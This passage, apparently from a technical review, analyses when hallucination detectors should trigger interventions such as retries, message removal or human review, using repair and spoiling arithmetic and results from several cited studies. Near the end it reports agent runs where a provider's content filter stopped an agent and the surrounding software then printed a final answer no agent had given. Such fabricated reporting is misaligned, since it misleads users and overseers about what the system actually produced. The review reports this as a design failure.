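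The p-value rule treats the three detectors alike. In the example with 999 reference cases, one detector is enough to trigger an intervention if at most eight of those cases score as high on it as the current case does. Log-odds weights can have a similar effect because they give a large weight to a detector that almost never flags a correct answer.

The order of the staged check matters. If the first model's samples disagree strongly, the system flags the answer without running the second model. If the samples agree, the system accepts the answer without running the second model, even if that model would have contradicted it.

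In the study of CF and IG, a rule requiring both flags caught 86.6% of the hallucinations, and a rule accepting either flag caught 92.4%. Precision was nearly the same, at 0.929 and 0.922. However, the published figures imply that about 82% of all the answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.90, compared with an F1 of 0.923 for the either-flag rule. The figures also imply that the either-flag rule flagged more than a third of the correct answers.

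## Experiments in which the trigger leads to an action

A trigger raises accuracy only if its interventions correct more answers than they spoil, and measures of detection accuracy don't show how many answers are corrected or spoiled. In one experiment, acting on the same flags raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points with one intervention and by 0.7 with another. In a second experiment, a detector helped a model remove three quarters of its false statements about images, but the model then answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

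### The balance of repair and spoiling

For an intervention that replaces the answer:

change in accuracy = (error rate × recall × chance of repair) − (share right × false-positive rate × chance of spoiling)

The chance of repair is the share of flagged wrong answers that the intervention corrects. The chance of spoiling is the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another uses computation but doesn't change accuracy.

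Suppose the trigger has a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and the intervention has a 0.4 chance of repair and a 0.15 chance of spoiling. These invented rates give the following results per 1,000 answers:

| | 20% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 56 | 14 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers spoiled | 12 | 14.25 |
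| Change in accuracy | +4.4 points | 0.0 points |

At an error rate of 5%, the system still intervenes on 130 answers but gains nothing. The trigger clearly matters at 20%, because intervening on every answer would lower accuracy by 4 points.

A better detector can produce a smaller gain if the errors it catches are harder to repair. Suppose a second detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, both better than the first detector's. If most of the errors it catches come from missing knowledge, a retry might repair only 10% of them. At a 20% error rate, accuracy would then rise by 1.0 point instead of 4.4.

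The same rates can be used in the cost-based threshold from the theory section, with the chance of repairing a wrong answer as the benefit and the chance of spoiling a correct one as the cost. Intervening helps on average when an answer's probability of being wrong exceeds 0.15/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 27%. A group of flags therefore breaks even at a precision of about 27%. The flags in the 5% column are close to this point, since 35 of the 130 are correct.

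A fixed threshold can therefore stop helping when the underlying model improves. Suppose a team sets its threshold when the model gets 80% of answers right and keeps it when a new version gets 95% right. Even if the detectors work as well as before, intervening no longer raises accuracy. If the remaining errors are also harder to fix, so that the chance of repair drops from 0.4 to 0.2, intervening lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. A stricter threshold could restore some of the benefit. If it lowered recall to 0.5 and the false-positive rate to 0.02, and the chance of repair stayed at 0.4, intervening would raise accuracy by 0.7 points.

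### One detector with several repairs

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language models. The first model answers a question and sends its answer and reasoning to a second, the receiver, which has its own evidence and gives the final answer. A wrong message can make the receiver answer incorrectly when it would have been right alone. In 77 of the 82 such cases the study examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the message.

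The study tested repairs with one detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message alongside the receiver's evidence and flagged conclusions that were probably wrong. The system then applied different repairs to the same flagged items. There were three benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, while MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA test answering questions that require facts from several passages. The accuracy scores for MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA give partial credit for matching words.

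| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 160 | 120 |
| Messages with a wrong answer | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Detector's recall | 61% | 43% | 44% |
| Detector's false-positive rate, calculated from the counts | 9% | 8% | 13% |
| Detector's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Accuracy with no intervention | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Change from Chain-of-Verification | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
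| Change from asking the receiver to refine its answer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| Change from rerunning the receiver | +4.7 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Change from removing the message | +6.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| Change from removing the message and using another model as receiver | +9.3 | +7.5 | +2.7 |

Most of the drop in precision from 92% to 35% comes from the lower error rate rather than from the detector failing on unfamiliar material. With its recall and false-positive rate on 2WikiMultihopQA, the detector would still have reached a precision of about 85% if 61% of the messages had been wrong, as on BIRD.

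Gong and colleagues also measured the effects of removing wrong and correct messages separately. On BIRD, removal raised accuracy by 10.9 points when the message was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 points when it was correct. The break-even precision, above which removal helps on average, is therefore 20.7/(20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%, well below the detector's 92%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, removing wrong messages hardly helped, so the break-even precision was about 94%. Accuracy fell because the detector's precision was only 35%. The 94% is a rough estimate, since only 16 messages in that set were wrong. On MuSiQue, the break-even precision was about 74%, slightly below the detector's 81%, which fits the small gain there.

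On BIRD, removing the message corrected a net nine of 150 questions. Rerunning the receiver corrected seven, so removal may account for only a small part of the gain. Chain-of-Verification corrected one. With so few questions, repairs with similar results could easily rank differently in another test.

The largest gains came from switching to another receiver, but much of this benefit may come from using a better model. Across eight replacements tested on BIRD, the replacement's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much it helped. If the better model is affordable, a designer should also test using it for every question.

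Another part of the study allows a rough version of that test. With no detector, removing the message and changing the receiver on every item raised accuracy by 8.3 points on BIRD and 9.7 on MuSiQue, but lowered it by 7.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA. If the replacement models were comparable, the detector added about a point on BIRD and lost about two on MuSiQue. It helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most messages were right and removing them all was harmful.

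The receiver's accuracy also depends on what information the system gives it. Accuracy improved more when the experimenters supplied the true location of an error than when they gave a general warning. Supplying a false location gave no improvement. These tests used correct answers that a live system wouldn't have, so they show the most that locating the error could contribute. The results still give designers a reason to pass on what each detector found as well as the combined score.

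### Better intermediate steps and worse answers

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) tested interventions during visual reasoning. A model was given an image, wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. A single detector checked the steps that described the image. When it flagged a step as unfaithful to the image, the model rewrote that step, making up to three attempts, and continued from there.

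On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details, the study compared three detectors for the same small reasoning model, ThinkLite-VL:

| Detector | Unfaithful steps, as a share of steps describing the image | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Using Qwen as the detector removed three quarters of the unfaithful steps but lowered accuracy below that of the model without intervention. In a separate comparison, Qwen and Claude 3.7 had agreed equally well with human annotators about unfaithful steps, each with a correlation of 0.66. A designer could not have used this measure of detection accuracy to predict which detector would improve the answers.

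Qwen's loss is nine questions and Claude's gain is 14, so either could be due to chance. Larger tests with Claude as the detector give stronger evidence that the intervention can help. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3% on 1,000 questions and from 78.7% to 82.8% on 2,200. But accuracy didn't improve for every model. With Claude as the detector, unfaithful steps by OpenVLThinker, another reasoning model, fell from 11.8% to 2.3% on MMVP, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%.

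One possible reason for the lower scores is that a model can reach its answer directly from the image and write an explanation that played no part in the choice. Rewriting a false step then improves the explanation without changing the answer. Rewriting may also disrupt reasoning that would have led to the correct answer. Uppaal and colleagues describe the first possibility but did not test whether either explains the lower scores.

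Repair was also less likely than the study's summary suggests. The detector triggered a rewrite for 5,532 steps. The first attempt passed the detector in 2,096 cases (38%), and later attempts raised the total to 60%. The remaining 2,217 steps never passed. The study describes "most" errors as corrected on the first attempt, which is true only of those that the system eventually corrected. These counts also depend on the detector's own standard, since a rewritten step that passes can still be false, and even a true step can lead to a wrong answer.

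### Changed answers that stay wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested systems with no separate detector. In some tests, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and could revise their own over five rounds. In others, a single model reviewed its first answer. The study counted any change of answer as a "detection", so a detection did not necessarily mean that the model had recognised an error.

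Nilayam and colleagues found that between 53% and 94% of revisions ended in a wrong answer across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. Accuracy can still rise under these conditions, contrary to their conclusion that more rounds or reviewers can't be expected to improve it unless this share falls. When GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems in their study, 84% of revisions ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of its first answers were wrong, so many revisions probably replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't lower accuracy.

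Readers can't tell whether revising helped without knowing how many of the revised answers were originally correct. The study reports that fewer than 2% of revisions changed a correct answer, but its accuracy figures are inconsistent with that claim.

The clearest case is GPT-4.1 reviewing its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Three runs gave 594 answers, of which about 395 were right before the review. The model changed 126 answers, and 43 of the new ones were right. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points, or 12 answers, so the review must have turned about 55 right answers into wrong ones. That number is at least 43 even if unreadable answers account for the 12 that seem to be missing from the revision counts. If the model had changed almost no right answers, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points.

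If the review changed an estimated 55 right answers to wrong ones, only 28 of its revisions replaced one wrong answer with another. It corrected 43 of the 71 wrong answers that it changed (61%), but it made wrong 14% of the answers that were right at the start. These reconstructed counts suggest that the model corrected errors fairly well, even though 66% of its revisions were wrong, and that its main fault was changing too many right answers. A good detector could reduce that fault by letting the model review only the answers most likely to be wrong.

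### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

HALMES uses one learned detector to decide when to apply contrastive decoding to an image description. The detector's input is attention patterns, which measure how much the model draws on the image, the prompt and its own earlier words. The detector scores each token, and the system decides each time whether to intervene.

HALMES uses a higher threshold to start an intervention than to stop it, because with one threshold, small fluctuations in the score could switch the intervention on and off repeatedly. With a single threshold of 0.70, scores of 0.72, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.68 would start it twice and stop it twice. With a starting threshold of 0.70 and a stopping threshold of 0.60, the intervention would continue through all four scores. The system also waits until the score has crossed a threshold a set number of times before switching.

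Hu and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds with the highest recall on validation data among those that kept the false-positive rate within a budget. They then compared budgets and gaps between the two thresholds, using Qwen3-VL-8B with one method of contrastive decoding:

| False-positive budget | Gap between thresholds | Descriptions with at least one hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 31% |
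| 10% | 0.10 | 46% |
| 15% | 0.10 | 49% |
| 5% | 0 | 41% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 46% |

A larger false-alarm budget led to more hallucinations, as expected if the extra interventions mostly fell on correct text and spoiled some of it. The evidence for a gap of 0.10 is weaker, because both neighbouring gaps did worse than no gap, which is hard to explain except by chance. The percentages are all whole numbers, so the test may have used only about 100 images. If so, the 10-point advantage over no gap is about one and a half standard errors.

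The low figure of 31% also didn't carry over to the main test, which used 300 other images from the same benchmark, AMBER. With the chosen thresholds, 37.3% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, the same as when contrastive decoding ran throughout. Ordinary sampling without any intervention did slightly better, at 35.6%. On this model, HALMES did worse than ordinary sampling whichever of the five contrastive decoding methods it used, although the differences of 2 to 4 points are small for 300 images.

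HALMES did better with a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, beating ordinary sampling on AMBER with four of the five methods. On 500 everyday photographs from MSCOCO, it beat ordinary sampling with all five methods on both models. A designer should compare a trigger with doing nothing as well as with constant intervention. Hu and colleagues report that HALMES avoided about 60% of the harm from constant intervention in most settings, but a trigger that does this could still be no better overall than leaving the model alone.

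They also tested whether the timing of the intervention mattered. HALMES applied contrastive decoding at about 70% of steps, so they compared it with intervening at a random 70% of steps. On 100 photographs, averaged over the five methods, 32.4% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object with HALMES, 36.9% with random timing and 37.0% without intervention. This control is useful for any trigger because it separates the detector's effect from the effect of intervening less often.

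The 70% figure is surprising for a system designed around a 5% false-positive budget. The budget applied to labelled stretches of text leading up to a noun, and it didn't limit how long an intervention could last once it started. A designer who wants to limit total intervention has to measure it separately.

Moving the detector to another model made false alarms much more common. The false-positive rate on Qwen rose from 13% with a detector trained on Qwen to 34% with one trained on InternVL. In the other direction, the rate on InternVL rose from 20% to 34%. The transferred detectors still had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.86, so a team that checked only how well they ranked examples could miss the increase.

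### What repair and spoiling mean for other actions

| Action | Repair | Spoiling | Which error costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry or correct | A wrong answer becomes right | A right answer becomes wrong | Neither: a missed error and a spoiled answer both leave the user with a wrong answer |
| Retrieve evidence | The evidence leads the model to the right answer | A false or irrelevant document leads it away from the right answer | Neither, though each false alarm also adds a search |
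| Withhold the answer | The user doesn't receive a wrong answer | The user doesn't receive a right answer | Usually a missed error in medicine; often a withheld right answer in casual search |
| Ask a person | The reviewer corrects a wrong answer | The reviewer changes or delays a right answer | Usually a missed error, until reviewers run out of time |

Withholding every flagged answer removes right answers as well as wrong ones. With a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, it removes 140 wrong and 80 right answers per 1,000 when 20% are wrong. Withholding is then worthwhile if giving a wrong answer is at least 0.57 times as bad as withholding a right one. When 5% are wrong, it removes 35 wrong and 95 right answers, and the threshold rises to 2.7 times as bad. Accuracy among the released answers rises in both cases, from 80% to 92% and from 95% to 98%, so anyone judging by that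 measure alone would always choose to withhold.

Human reviewers can repair most of the wrong answers they see and spoil few of the right ones, but review takes time. Suppose they correct 90% of the wrong answers they see and spoil 2% of the right ones. At a 20% error rate, they read 220 answers per 1,000 for a net gain of 124 right answers, or one for every 1.8 they read. At a 5% error rate, they read 130 for a net gain of about 30, or one for every 4.4. Review still improves accuracy at the lower error rate, but reviewers must read more than twice as many answers for each right answer gained.

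For retrieval, the quality of the source affects both how often wrong answers are repaired and how often right ones are spoiled. The messages that Gong and colleagues studied work similarly to retrieved documents, because both add outside text to what the model reads. With GPT-4o mini as the receiver, on 2WikiMultihopQA, where 87% of messages were right, they repaired 29 of 53 wrong answers and spoiled one of 67 right ones. On BIRD, where 39% of messages were right, they repaired 14 of 92 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of 58 right ones. A trigger would add little on 2WikiMultihopQA, since showing every message does almost no harm. On BIRD, showing a message improves expected accuracy only if the receiver's own answer is more than 58% likely to be wrong.

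A warning label may not protect the model from bad evidence. On two of the question sets, relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference to how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Instructing the model to give priority to its own evidence didn't reduce the damage either.

### Long tasks and deployed systems

In a long task, a trigger may fire after an error has already shaped many later steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, which use tools and pass work to one another. In 29 runs, an agent or an automatic check flagged a problem. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

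These results can't be used to estimate the chance of repair, because the sample contains only failed runs and a successful repair could have turned a failed run into a successful one. The analysis is useful for showing how interventions fail. According to the annotations, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so restarting from that state would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators.

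They also found that one system's trigger had caused trouble in another. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, a content filter at the model provider rejected a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The filter was checking for prohibited content, not errors, but a trigger that withholds answers could cause the same problem. The rest of the system has to recognise that an answer was withheld and must not supply one itself.

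None of these works measures the effect of a weighted vote of several detectors. CyberCorrect acted on such a vote, but its tests did not isolate the vote's contribution. HALMES and the multi-agent repair experiment each use one detector, and the visual-reasoning study tries three, one at a time. *Detection Without Correction* uses none, and the analysis of failed runs only records whatever raised a flag.

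These experiments also all use benchmark tasks, so they provide no first-hand evidence from a live service. Two systems built for practical use, PROBE for Wi-Fi faults and the medical system in *MAM-AI*, come closer. But the precision reported for the medical detector does not measure how many answers improved after a warning.

A team running such a system can directly measure how often interventions repair wrong answers and spoil correct ones by saving the answer from before each intervention and grading both versions. This requires more data than a detection test, because only flagged answers provide information. In the example with a 5% error rate, 1,000 answers produce 130 flags, and the estimated change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. That sample is large enough to rule out a large benefit, but not to distinguish a slight benefit from slight harm.
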